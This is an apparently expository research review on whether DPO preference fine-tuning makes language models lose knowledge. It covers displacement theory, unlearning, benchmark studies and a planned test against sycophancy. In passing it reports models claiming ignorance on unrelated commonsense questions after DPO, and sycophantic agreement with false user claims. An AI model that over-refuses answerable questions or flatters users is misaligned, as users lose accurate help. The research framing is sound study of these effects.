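Razin and colleagues have a theorem that explains this for one-word answers. A model scores each token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token, $W_z$. During training on one pair, the log-probability of any other token $z$ rises in proportion to

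$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

plus a term that is the same for every token. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" cancels much of what the two words share, including their negative sense, and the remainder can lie closer to "Yes". The theorem holds under a strong simplification, in which the internal state for each text is a free quantity that training can adjust separately. In a real network, the states for all texts come from the same weights. The theory therefore leaves out most of the route by which a pair about manners could affect a question about drugs.

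For longer answers, Pal and colleagues had suspected pairs whose texts differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues tested that idea against a measure derived from their own theory, the CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H(y_w),\,H(y_l)\rangle-\lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

Here $H(y)$ is the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of an answer. The pairs in two public preference datasets were ranked by CHES score, and a model was trained separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the CHES score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, while at the lowest scores it rose. Ranking the pairs by edit distance instead barely predicted these changes.

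The same thing happened in a realistic safety task. Razin and colleagues had models write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as preferred over compliance, and ran DPO to make the models refuse more often. The models were already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

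Pairs that teach tone have a similar structure, because both answers usually contain the same facts. DPO on such pairs might move probability from a correct dose to a wrong one, but these experiments don't test that. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO has often improved scores on general benchmarks, which suggests that displacement is often benign.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different account of where the probability goes, which they call the squeezing effect. A model uses the softmax function to turn its token scores into probabilities. When training pushes down one token, the gradient raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and one large step pushes down the last, the probabilities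 become about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains 0.10. Less than 0.01 of that comes from the rejected token, and the rest comes from the two tokens that training never targeted.

Ren and Sutherland proved the effect for logistic regression and measured it in small language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs and tracked many kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected answers. Every kind of answer they had prepared in advance lost probability. To find out what gained probability, they recorded the model's most probable token at each position in the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than that of the chosen answers had risen during SFT. Eight epochs is a long run (the Thomson team's geopolitical DPO stage ran for one),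 so the size of the effect can't be applied directly to shorter runs.

The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. For a one-token pair, the push towards the chosen token exactly cancels the squeeze in the scores, leaving the overlap between token vectors that Razin and colleagues describe. Longer answers soon diverge, and the rejected tokens then follow words that the chosen answer doesn't contain. Squeezing can occur there because no push towards a chosen token directly opposes it. Yan and colleagues argue instead that the probability disperses at random over unseen answers. They tested a toy network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in a pair. The chosen answers gained probability at first, then declined, and the lost probability went to the two unseen answers. The effect was milder when the model initially gave its training answers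 a fair probability. With only two unseen answers, the experiment can hardly distinguish random dispersal from squeezing.

Nobody has a general rule for real answers. Razin and colleagues leave finding one to future work, and Lambert writes that the practical impact of the falling probabilities is not well known.

### What the reference model leaves unguarded

All of this concerns prompts in the training set. As Liu and colleagues describe, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is only implicit in DPO's loss. That loss is computed only on the training pairs, so the penalty doesn't directly constrain how the model responds to other prompts.

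The original RLHF objective averages its penalty over the training prompts and the answers the model itself writes to them. It leaves out prompts from other fields, but covers the whole range of answers to the prompts it has. DPO's loss covers only two answers per prompt. If someone scrambled a model's answers to every question about contract law but left its probabilities on the training pairs unchanged, the DPO loss would be identical, because the formula uses none of the model's other probabilities. Training won't necessarily cause such damage. Gradient steps start from the reference model and are usually small, which protects distant fields to some extent, as does any lack of overlap between the subjects inside the network.

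The penalty can also fail on the training pairs themselves. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, and the data contains enough comparisons to show it. The loss is then lowest where the sigmoid of beta times the margin equals 0.8, which is a margin of about 14 when beta is 0.1. Any larger margin increases the loss, which keeps the margin from growing indefinitely. But most preference sets contain each pair only once, with one winner. The observed rate is then 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of beta. Lambert describes beta as fixing the distance between the final model and the reference, which is true of the exact solution for a given reward. When one answer always wins in the data, that distance depends on when training stops.

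Azar and colleagues identified this weakness, and according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), they demonstrated in a small synthetic problem that DPO can overfit because of it. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

$$\left(m-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ is a positive setting. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains, the best model under this loss has a constant margin over the reference. With $\tau$ at 0.1 the target is 5, and overshooting costs as much as falling short. Even so, IPO's loss also depends only on the training pairs, so it limits how far the margin grows and says nothing about contract law.

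### How one pair reaches another prompt

The path from a training pair to an unrelated question runs through the shared weights, and for a single small step one can write it down. Let $g(x,y)$ again be the change to the weights that would raise the log-probability of $y$ fastest, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For an answer $y'$ to some other prompt $x'$, the log-probability changes by approximately

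$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\bigl\langle g(x',y'),\;g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\bigr\rangle$$

The inner product in angle brackets measures how far two directions of weight change agree. Suppose one direction raises the probability of a correct drug dose and the other makes polite answers more likely than curt ones. If the two are unrelated, the product is zero and training on politeness leaves the probability of the correct dose unchanged. If they agree, the training makes the correct dose more probable, and if they oppose each other, less probable. DPO's loss has no term that keeps the product near zero.

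Ren and Sutherland build their analysis on a fuller version of this formula and illustrate it with handwritten digits. Training a small network on a picture of a 4 also makes it more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4, but barely changes its predictions for pictures that look nothing like a 4. They found a related effect in language models, which became more likely during SFT to answer one training question with the answer to another. They suggest that this is one source of false statements after fine-tuning. The language-model result covers only SFT, and only questions that were in the training set.

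Measuring the product for whole answers in a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, uses the same formula to quantify how training on one prompt affects another, but applies it only to the first token of the answer and approximates it to save memory. None of these papers reports the product between a set of behavioural pairs and questions from a professional field.

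How much harm accumulates over a full run is therefore conjecture, but it would depend partly on whether the steps push in the same direction. Suppose each of 10,000 steps changes the log-probability of a correct answer by 0.0001. If the changes go up and down at random, they will typically add up to about 0.01, which changes the answer's probability by about 1%. If they all go down, they add up to 1, and the answer loses 63% of its probability. Narrow preference training is plausibly closer to the second case than training on varied pairs is, because its pairs keep pushing in similar directions.

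The same shift would do more harm to some facts than to others. If a model gives a probability of 0.99 to the right capital of France and 0.001 to the runner-up, the gap between their log-probabilities has to shrink by almost 7 before the model's top answer changes. If it gives 0.40 to the right dose of a rare drug and 0.35 to a wrong one, the gap has to shrink by only about 0.13. On this reasoning, the model would first lose specialised knowledge that it holds only weakly, and tests built on famous facts would miss the loss.

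### Removing knowledge on purpose

Researchers in machine unlearning want a model to lose particular knowledge, such as private data or the text of a copyrighted book, and keep the rest. One of their standard tools comes directly from DPO. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treated the material to be forgotten as rejected answers and dropped the chosen answer from the loss:

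$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{forget}}}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(-\beta\,\Delta(y)\bigr)\bigr]$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\text{forget}}$ is the set of questions and answers that the model should forget. Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps DPO's frozen reference model and reduces its updates in a similar way as training takes effect. The weight on each answer's update is proportional to $2\sigma(\beta\,\Delta(y))$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable.

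NPO weakens its updates as the unwanted text becomes less likely, which helps a good deal. The older method, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly without weakening the updates in this way. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, gradient ascent quickly drove general ability to zero and left the model writing gibberish. For logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples, they prove that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. They also prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as beta approaches zero.

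But slower damage is still damage, and NPO usually needs help to protect everything else. Zhang and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They first taught Llama-2-7B-chat all the authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. When the target was 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retention term, an extra loss on material the model should keep, both forgot them convincingly and preserved most of the model's usefulness. The more weight they gave that term, the more general ability survived. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, likewise report that researchers often combine NPO with a retention term to avoid losing general knowledge, and that without one, NPO and its extensions still do noticeable harm to it. A common retention term is

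$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)\bigr]$$

Ordinary DPO lacks this term, which applies the penalty from the RLHF objective to prompts from the fields the developer wants to protect.

The comparison is limited because NPO trains directly on the facts it is meant to remove, whereas a set of politeness pairs contains no drug doses. DPO also keeps a chosen answer, which gives the model something sensible to say instead. The unlearning results therefore can't indicate how much an ordinary DPO run would harm medical knowledge. They also don't prove erasure, because the TOFU measure compares the model's outputs with those of a model that never saw the authors, and a model that had only suppressed the knowledge could pass that test too. The results do show that a model can lose knowledge, including knowledge nobody meant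 to remove, despite a frozen reference model and a self-limiting push. The form of the loss therefore isn't enough to establish that DPO preserves knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues also ran DPO on the invented authors. The models tended to claim ignorance too broadly, answering "I don't know" even to commonsense questions unrelated to the authors.

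## What measurements before and after DPO have found

Several groups have tested models just before and just after DPO, and their results differ. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 8 points during DPO, while another gained 8. Scores on broad knowledge tests have changed less, usually by a few points at most in either direction. Much of the variation comes from differences in the preference pairs, the size of the training steps, and what had been done to the model before DPO.

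### Seven models trained on law and medicine

CapTrack is the broadest of these studies. Thede and colleagues took seven Instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained each separately on legal and medical data. In each field they tried SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. Each preference set held about 126,000 pairs, of which about 40% concerned the field and the rest covered general chat, reasoning and coding. The medical pairs used the kind of questions people ask doctors online, and their labels reflected medical correctness as well as clarity, empathy and safety, so they taught some medical knowledge as well as behaviour.

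Thede and colleagues sorted 28 existing benchmarks into three groups:

- **Can** covers what a model is able to do under good prompting. It includes knowledge, reasoning, the use of information in the prompt, and whether performance holds up when the wording, topic or language changes.
- **Will** covers what a model does by default, such as whether it refuses, how much ground its answers cover and how long they are.
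- **How** covers how reliably a model carries out instructions, for example by keeping to a format, calling software tools correctly or remembering a commitment from earlier in a conversation.

The first two groups roughly separate the knowledge a model can produce under a good prompt from the knowledge it uses by default. The "good" prompts were only the benchmark's own prompt or a rewording of it, so a model with a lower "can" score may still have the knowledge in suppressed form.

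The study reports relative changes, so a fall from 80 to 76 and a fall from 40 to 38 both count as 5%. The researchers acknowledge that this makes a strong model look more stable than a weak one that lost the same number of points. The table gives some of their results for legal training.

| Ability | DPO alone | SFT alone |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and basic skills | largely unchanged | −4.3% (Llama), −11.3% (Gemma) |
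| Reasoning | −1.2% (Llama) | −8.2% (Llama) |
| Performance in other languages | about −9% in the affected families | up to −29.4% (Llama) |
| Tool use | −5.3% (Qwen) | −7.2% (Llama) |
| Length of answers | up to −6.7% | −35.8% (Llama), −39.3% (Gemma) |

On average, DPO preserved knowledge well. The largest loss was on multilingual tests, where Llama and Qwen got worse but Gemma hardly changed. These tests consisted of mathematics problems and questions about a passage that contained the answer, so the lower scores are weak evidence that the models lost stored facts. The loss would still matter to a clinic that uses the model in Hindi or Arabic. Llama models also became less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Their refusal score fell by 7.1% after DPO, compared with 1.1% for Qwen.

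In the main runs, DPO's learning rate was one-fifth of SFT's, which might have explained why it did less damage. In the matched comparison, DPO therefore had the same number of examples, mix of fields, learning rate and batch size as SFT. Its average forgetting rose only from 2.43% to 2.71%, still far below SFT's 12.66%, so gentler settings are unlikely to explain the gap. But SFT's average includes its drastic effects on length and formatting in Llama and Gemma, so the gap in knowledge alone is smaller.

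It is also unclear which loss the study used. The text describes standard DPO, but the list of settings includes an "RPO α" of 0.2. In common training software, a setting of that name adds a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. If that term was active, it may have contributed to the stability that the study attributes to DPO.

The researchers evaluated every model three times with different random seeds, but these repeats don't show how much the results would vary if they trained the same model again. The study also provides little evidence about individual professions. It used 500 questions from SuperGPQA, a benchmark that spans 285 graduate disciplines. That is an average of fewer than two questions per discipline, so a model could lose most of its pharmacology knowledge without a visible change in its score.

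The results within medicine, reported in an appendix, are less reassuring than the averages. After DPO on the medical pairs, GPT-4o-mini rated every model's new answers better than its old ones in 69% to 89% of comparisons. All seven models also got better at judging whether a text gave strong, weak or no health advice. But on a third test, in which models classified biomedical passages as describing a cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell by 44.7% and Qwen3-14B's by 17.1%, while Gemma-3-4B's rose by 175%. Changes this large probably have more to do with how each model handled the four labels than with its medical knowledge, much like the 30-point fall in label-sorting that Yuan found. Even so, GPT-4o-mini rated the new medical answers of the two declining models better more than 80% of the time, so a team that checked only whether the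 answers had improved would have missed the decline.

### Pairs about harmlessness

Kim and colleagues came closer to what a small team might do. They trained two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from 2022 in which people chose between two replies from an AI assistant. That half contains 42,537 training pairs. They made three passes through the pairs with beta at 0.1, updating all the weights, and also trained each model on a random 5% of the pairs.

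Five benchmarks measured general ability: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects), IFEval (following instructions), ARC-Challenge (school science), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K.

| Test | Llama before | All pairs | Random 5% | Qwen before | All pairs | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.78 | 65.66 | 67.72 | 73.49 | 73.00 | 73.16 |
| IFEval | 80.55 | 74.12 | 79.34 | 76.37 | 73.53 | 76.70 |
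| ARC-Challenge | 83.62 | 79.86 | 83.19 | 89.51 | 88.74 | 88.99 |
| HumanEval | 66.46 | 60.98 | 65.85 | 84.15 | 84.15 | 82.93 |
| GSM8K | 84.91 | 76.57 | 82.79 | 84.08 | 80.74 | 82.34 |
| Average | 76.86 | 71.44 | 75.78 | 81.52 | 80.03 | 80.82 |

Llama lost an average of 5.42 points and Qwen lost 1.49 after DPO with the same preference pairs and settings. In both models, MMLU fell less than mathematics or instruction-following did. The pairs did not teach arithmetic, so Llama's 8-point fall on GSM8K is a clear case of unintended loss, although some of it may reflect a change in how the model writes out answers.

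Llama lost only 1.08 points when trained on a random 5% of the pairs, and it kept most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues measured the benefit as the share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the chosen reply a higher probability than the rejected one. Llama's share rose by 7.00 points, compared with 8.67 for the full set. Qwen's rose by only 3.46 points, compared with 8.06. Training on the smaller set took roughly 50 steps instead of 1,000, so the effect of seeing fewer pairs can't be separated from that of taking fewer steps.

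The benefit looks modest in absolute terms. Llama ranked 45% of the held-out pairs correctly before DPO, which is worse than chance, and 54% afterwards. This measure also doesn't show whether the replies the model writes became less harmful.

### Which pairs do the damage

Kim and colleagues then asked whether some pairs carry more risk than others, and studied three features that a developer can compute before training. One is the reference margin,

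$$\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. It measures how strongly the reference model already favours the chosen answer, per token. If the margin is large and positive, the model has little to learn from the pair. If it is large and negative, the pair asks the model to overturn a firm preference, which may take a large change in the weights. The risk score penalises both extremes, and for Llama it counts positive margins three times as heavily as negative ones.

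DPO's loss weights each pair only by its preference margin, not its reference margin. The preference margin starts at zero for every pair, so the loss cannot skip pairs whose preference the model had already learnt before training.

Another feature is the difference in length between the two answers. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so if $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average changes per token, the preference margin is

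$$m=|y_w|\,a_w-|y_l|\,a_l$$

If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, training that raises every token's log-probability by 0.01 increases the margin by 2, although the model has learnt nothing about which answer is better. Kim and colleagues argue that pairs with very unequal lengths produce large updates with little information about quality.

The last feature is how similar a pair's vocabulary is to that of a sample of general-ability questions. The researchers measured this with TF-IDF, a standard method that gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. They expected pairs with similar vocabulary to interfere more with general ability, because training on them would change the model weights used to answer the general-ability questions.

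To test these ideas, the researchers sorted the HH-RLHF pairs by each feature in turn, split them into five equal groups, and trained a separate copy of Llama on each group. The table shows how many points each copy lost on average across the five benchmarks.

| Group | Sorted by reference margin | Sorted by length difference | Sorted by vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
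| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 2.19 | 0.85 |

With the number of pairs held constant, the loss ranged from 0.08 to 3.48 points depending on which pairs were used. The most damaging group was also among the least useful, raising the share of correctly ranked pairs by 1.75 points, compared with 3.33 for the safest group. Nearly all the extra damage came from the 20% of pairs with the most extreme reference margins. Length difference had a weaker and less regular effect. Contrary to the theory, having vocabulary similar to the general questions did not predict forgetting, but the model learned less about the preferences from the most similar pairs.

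BALIGN, the selection method developed in this work, adds up the three risk scores and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. On the harmlessness half of the dataset, it reduced the average loss to 0.93 points for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and Llama's gain in ranking rose to 10.82 points, more than with the full set. But for Llama, a random 5% had already reduced the loss from 5.42 to 1.08, so BALIGN reduced it by only another 0.15. BALIGN's advantage over random selection was larger on the helpfulness half, where Llama lost 0.86 points with BALIGN and 2.09 with random pairs.

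Most of BALIGN's advantage came from mathematics and programming rather than knowledge. On MMLU, it scored about a quarter of a point higher than random selection for Llama and slightly lower for Qwen. After helpfulness training, Qwen scored 72.89 on MMLU with BALIGN and 73.02 with the full dataset. These differences are tiny, but they give no reason to think that the method protects knowledge in particular.

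### Open recipes in which scores rose

Some developers publish their model at each stage of training, which makes it easy to compare versions from before and after DPO. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took two such models that had been through SFT but not preference training, and tested them on 11 benchmarks before and after DPO with the developers' own preference data.

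| Test | Tülu 3 8B before | After | OLMo 2 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.1 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| PopQA | 29.6 | 30.3 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 83.1 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 80.4 | 66.5 | 72.3 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| Average of all 11 | 57.2 | 63.0 | 50.0 | 54.8 |

PopQA is the most informative row about knowledge. Its questions are short and factual, many of them about obscure people, places and works, so a model can seldom reason its way to an answer. PopQA scores barely changed in either model, while the mathematics scores rose by 5 to 11 points. This suggests that DPO improved how the models worked through problems but left their factual knowledge about the same. A higher average score therefore isn't evidence that a model gained knowledge, or that it kept all it had.

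Geng and colleagues mainly studied whether a model can learn from answers worse than its own. Their "delta learning" hypothesis is that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. They replaced Tülu's preference data with pairs in which the chosen answer came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger Qwen model scored only 15.7 on PopQA, about half of Tülu's score. Yet DPO on these pairs did not reduce Tülu's knowledge, and it scored 31.7 on PopQA and 69.4 on MMLU afterwards.

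Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, removed every answer written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's MMLU score from 71.8 to 65.7, while DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, left it at 72.0. Because both methods used the same chosen answers, the comparison is good evidence that DPO can do less damage than SFT.

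DPO sometimes made the model worse in Geng and colleagues' experiments. They built 21 preference sets by pairing answers from Qwen models of different sizes, always treating the larger model's answer as the chosen one. Two of the sets paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, and training on either set lowered Tülu's average below its starting point. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers dropped during these runs, as in likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that displacement is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good answers less likely.

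### Small and specialised models

Two teams used DPO as one stage in building a specialist model. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter Llama models in statistics. Their preference pairs covered statistics and mathematics, with answers generated by Google's Gemini. They tested statistics with 287 multiple-choice questions from practice exams, mathematics with GSM8K, and general reasoning with school science questions.

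In the study's best model, which began as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DPO raised the mathematics score from 54.59 to 58.98 and the science score from 40.61 to 41.81. Statistics rose from 41.11 to 41.46, a gain of one correct answer. DPO recovered only part of what the model had lost in mathematics and science during SFT, since the original Instruct model had scored 64.44 and 43.60 in those subjects before the statistics training.

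The outcome was different when Zeng and Huang began with the pretrained model. They trained it in two ways, both of which included further pretraining on statistical text and then SFT. In the first, DPO lowered the GSM8K score from 33.89 to 27.90. In the second, which added general instruction training, DPO lowered it from 36.47 to 26.99. Zeng and Huang think the first model followed instructions too poorly to learn from the preference data. That can't be the whole explanation, since the model with extra instruction training lost more. Statistics and science scores hardly changed in either case, so testing only those subjects would have missed the drop in GSM8K.

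Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) built MedLLM, a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters. They made preference pairs from the training questions of medical benchmarks, with the correct option as the chosen answer and a wrong option as the rejected one. DPO raised scores on all four medical tests by between 0.3 and 2.7 points. (The paper's text mentions a slight fall on the medical part of MMLU, but its tables show a rise from 29.7 to 32.4.) The gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers grew fivefold, from 0.10 to 0.54, while average accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and added little new knowledge.

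Neither study provides much evidence about collateral loss. The medical model was trained for the kind of exam used to test it, and it had little knowledge to lose, since it scored only 3 to 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing on three of the four tests. In the statistics project, only one test, on school science, covered material that the preference pairs did not address.

### Why the results differ

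Three of these studies applied DPO to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which makes them easier to compare. Kim and colleagues found a clear loss, Geng and colleagues found a slight gain, and Thede and colleagues found small average losses in the Llama family.

The size of the training steps probably explains part of this. Kim and colleagues trained their model on 42,537 pairs three times, or about 128,000 pairs in all. Thede and colleagues trained theirs on 126,000 pairs once. Beta was 0.1 in both studies, but the learning rate was 25 times as high in Kim's, at 5 × 10⁻⁶ compared with 2 × 10⁻⁷. Two studies could therefore use the same method, beta and amount of data and still change their models by very different amounts.

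The preference pairs also differed. Geng and colleagues mostly took the preferred answer from the more capable of two models, so training on their pairs rewarded competence as well as style. The replies in the harmlessness data came from 2022 assistants, and people chose the less harmful reply in each pair, whether or not it was well reasoned. Llama's initial ranking score was 45%, so its own probabilities agreed little with those choices.

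The topic of a preference set, whether broad or narrow, seems to be a poor predictor of the damage it will do. Llama lost almost as much from the helpfulness pairs (5.35 points) as from the harmlessness pairs (5.42). Thede and colleagues replaced their legal data with general data of the same size and found no consistent advantage, though they pooled the results for SFT and DPO. Reference margins and model family were better predictors, at least in the runs by Kim and colleagues.

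The training a model had before DPO also affects the result. Tülu, OLMo and the best statistics model all went through DPO straight after SFT, and all improved. Thede and colleagues found the same recovery when they ran DPO after their own SFT. Llama's instruction-following score was 13.5% below the original after SFT, but only 1.7% below it after DPO. A finished Instruct model has usually been through preference training already, so there is less lost performance for DPO to restore and more that it could damage. This pattern isn't reliable either, because the statistics models that started from a pretrained Llama also went from SFT to DPO and got worse.

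### Narrow pairs and distant fields

These studies don't directly show whether a model trained to be less flattering, for example, still understands drug interactions. Answering that would require narrow preference training followed by separate tests in specialised fields far from the preference pairs, and no published study seems to have done both.

The harmlessness experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Its preference pairs all target one behaviour, and MMLU includes questions on professional medicine, law and chemistry. But the study reports only an overall MMLU score. If the 57 subjects counted equally, Qwen's fall of 0.49 points could mean that every subject fell slightly, or that three subjects fell about 9 points each and the other 54 stayed the same.

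Yuan's company-filing pairs were also narrow, but the tests of tasks they didn't cover measured extraction and sorting, not expertise in another profession. Geng and colleagues ran an even narrower experiment, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two. The model went from writing about six headings per answer to writing 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. They didn't test its knowledge, but the result shows how far a model can overshoot when every pair favours the same change.

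The table collects the main results. Changes are in percentage points except in the first row, which gives relative changes.

| Study | Starting model | Pairs | Fields tested | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thede and colleagues | Seven Instruct models, 4B to 80B | 126,000, about 40% legal or medical | Knowledge, reasoning, languages, default behaviour, instructions | −2.4% on average, −2.7% in the matched run |
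| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42,537 on harmlessness | General knowledge, science, mathematics, programming, instructions | −5.42 on average, MMLU −3.12 |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The same | The same | −1.49 on average, MMLU −0.49 |
| Geng and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B after SFT | Tülu 3 preference data, varied prompts | 11 general benchmarks | +5.8 on average, MMLU +3.7, PopQA +0.7 |
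| Geng and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B after SFT | OLMo 2 preference data, varied prompts | 11 general benchmarks | +4.8 on average, MMLU +0.5, PopQA −0.1 |
| Geng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback, weaker models' answers only | 8 general benchmarks | +0.6 on average, MMLU +0.2 |
| Zeng and Huang | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after statistics SFT | Statistics and mathematics | Statistics, mathematics, school science | +0.35, +4.39, +1.20 |
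| Zeng and Huang | Pretrained Llama-3.2-3B after statistics pretraining and SFT | Statistics and mathematics | Statistics, mathematics, school science | +0.35, −5.99, −0.18 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 0.1B medical model after SFT | Medical exam questions | Four medical benchmarks | +0.3 to +2.7 |
| Yuan | 4B model | 549 on company filings | Extraction, sorting queries | −0.55, −30 |

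## Setting up a test: training runs, comparisons and domain questions

Since no published study seems to have combined narrow preference training with tests in distant professional fields, a team that needs the answer for its own model has to run its own test. Suppose a hypothetical team has a study assistant, an open Instruct model with 8 billion parameters, that agrees too readily when a student says something false. The team writes 5,000 preference pairs about geography, history, sport and everyday science. In half of them, the user makes a mistaken claim, which the chosen answer corrects and the rejected answer accepts. In the other half, the user is right, and the chosen answer confirms the claim while the rejected answer wrongly objects. Without the second half, the model could reach a low loss by contradicting every user. The team wants to know whether DPO on these pairs makes the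 model lose any knowledge of pharmacology, contract law or organic chemistry.

### Step 1: Write down the claim

The team first predicts that, after DPO on the 5,000 pairs, the model's accuracy on plainly asked questions will be at most 2 points below the starting model's in each of the three fields. The questions are asked plainly to test what the model does by default, rather than what a clever prompt can draw out of it. The limit applies to each field separately so that a gain in law can't hide a loss in pharmacology.

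The non-inferiority margin is 2 points, a figure the team should base on how people use the model. A fall of 2 points means one more wrong answer in every 50, which might be acceptable for a study assistant but probably not for a hospital that uses the model to check doses. The starting model abandons a correct answer 30% of the time when a user objects, and the team also writes down its target of 10%.

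Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, show why such a commitment is useful. They trained models to reason in Greek and registered their targets before a final stage of reinforcement learning. After that stage, the model obeyed an instruction to think in English 9.1 points more often. The gain was real, but they reported that it fell short of their registered target.

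Teams often choose the margin for acceptable loss only after seeing the scores. They then tend to set it just above the largest loss they observed and justify it with reasons nobody had written down beforehand.

### Step 2: Choose the runs

The team tests the starting model and trains four others from it, because a single before-and-after comparison can't identify the cause of a drop in scores.

| Run | Training | What it helps to rule out |
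|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | That the test itself produces the difference |
| Narrow DPO | The 5,000 pairs | (the run in question) |
| SFT | The chosen answers only | That the loss depends on the rejected answers |
| Shuffled DPO | The same pairs, with chosen and rejected swapped in a random half | That any DPO run on these texts would do the same harm |
| Broad DPO | 5,000 pairs on varied prompts | That the loss comes from the narrowness of the pairs |

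The team must run its own test of the starting model, using the same software as for the trained models. If it copies the score from the developer's website, a difference in prompts or scoring will look like forgetting. The sign of this mistake is a similar loss in every trained model, including the one trained on shuffled data.

The SFT run trains the model on the same good answers without the bad ones, and will probably change behaviour less. When Blank and colleagues ran SFT on the chosen answers from Olmo 3's preference data, sycophancy rose less than half as much as under DPO. Six other methods that contrast good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO. If the SFT run loses as much pharmacology as narrow DPO, training on the good answers alone is enough to explain the loss.

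Shuffling takes more care than it appears to. Suppose the team swaps each pair with probability $\varepsilon$. At the first step every pair pushes equally hard, and a swapped pair pushes in the opposite direction, so the average push is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,d-\varepsilon\,d=(1-2\varepsilon)\,d$$

where $d$ is the push from correctly labelled pairs. Swapping 40% of the pairs leaves a fifth of it. Even that is enough to teach a model something. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained by DPO on clean labels ranked 63.3% of pairs correctly, and with 40% of the labels flipped at random it still managed 57.0%. Only at one half, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, do the labels become pure noise. So the team swaps exactly 1,250 pairs in which the user is wrong and 1,250 in which the user is right. It saves the list, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted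 Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) recommends for fair comparison between methods.

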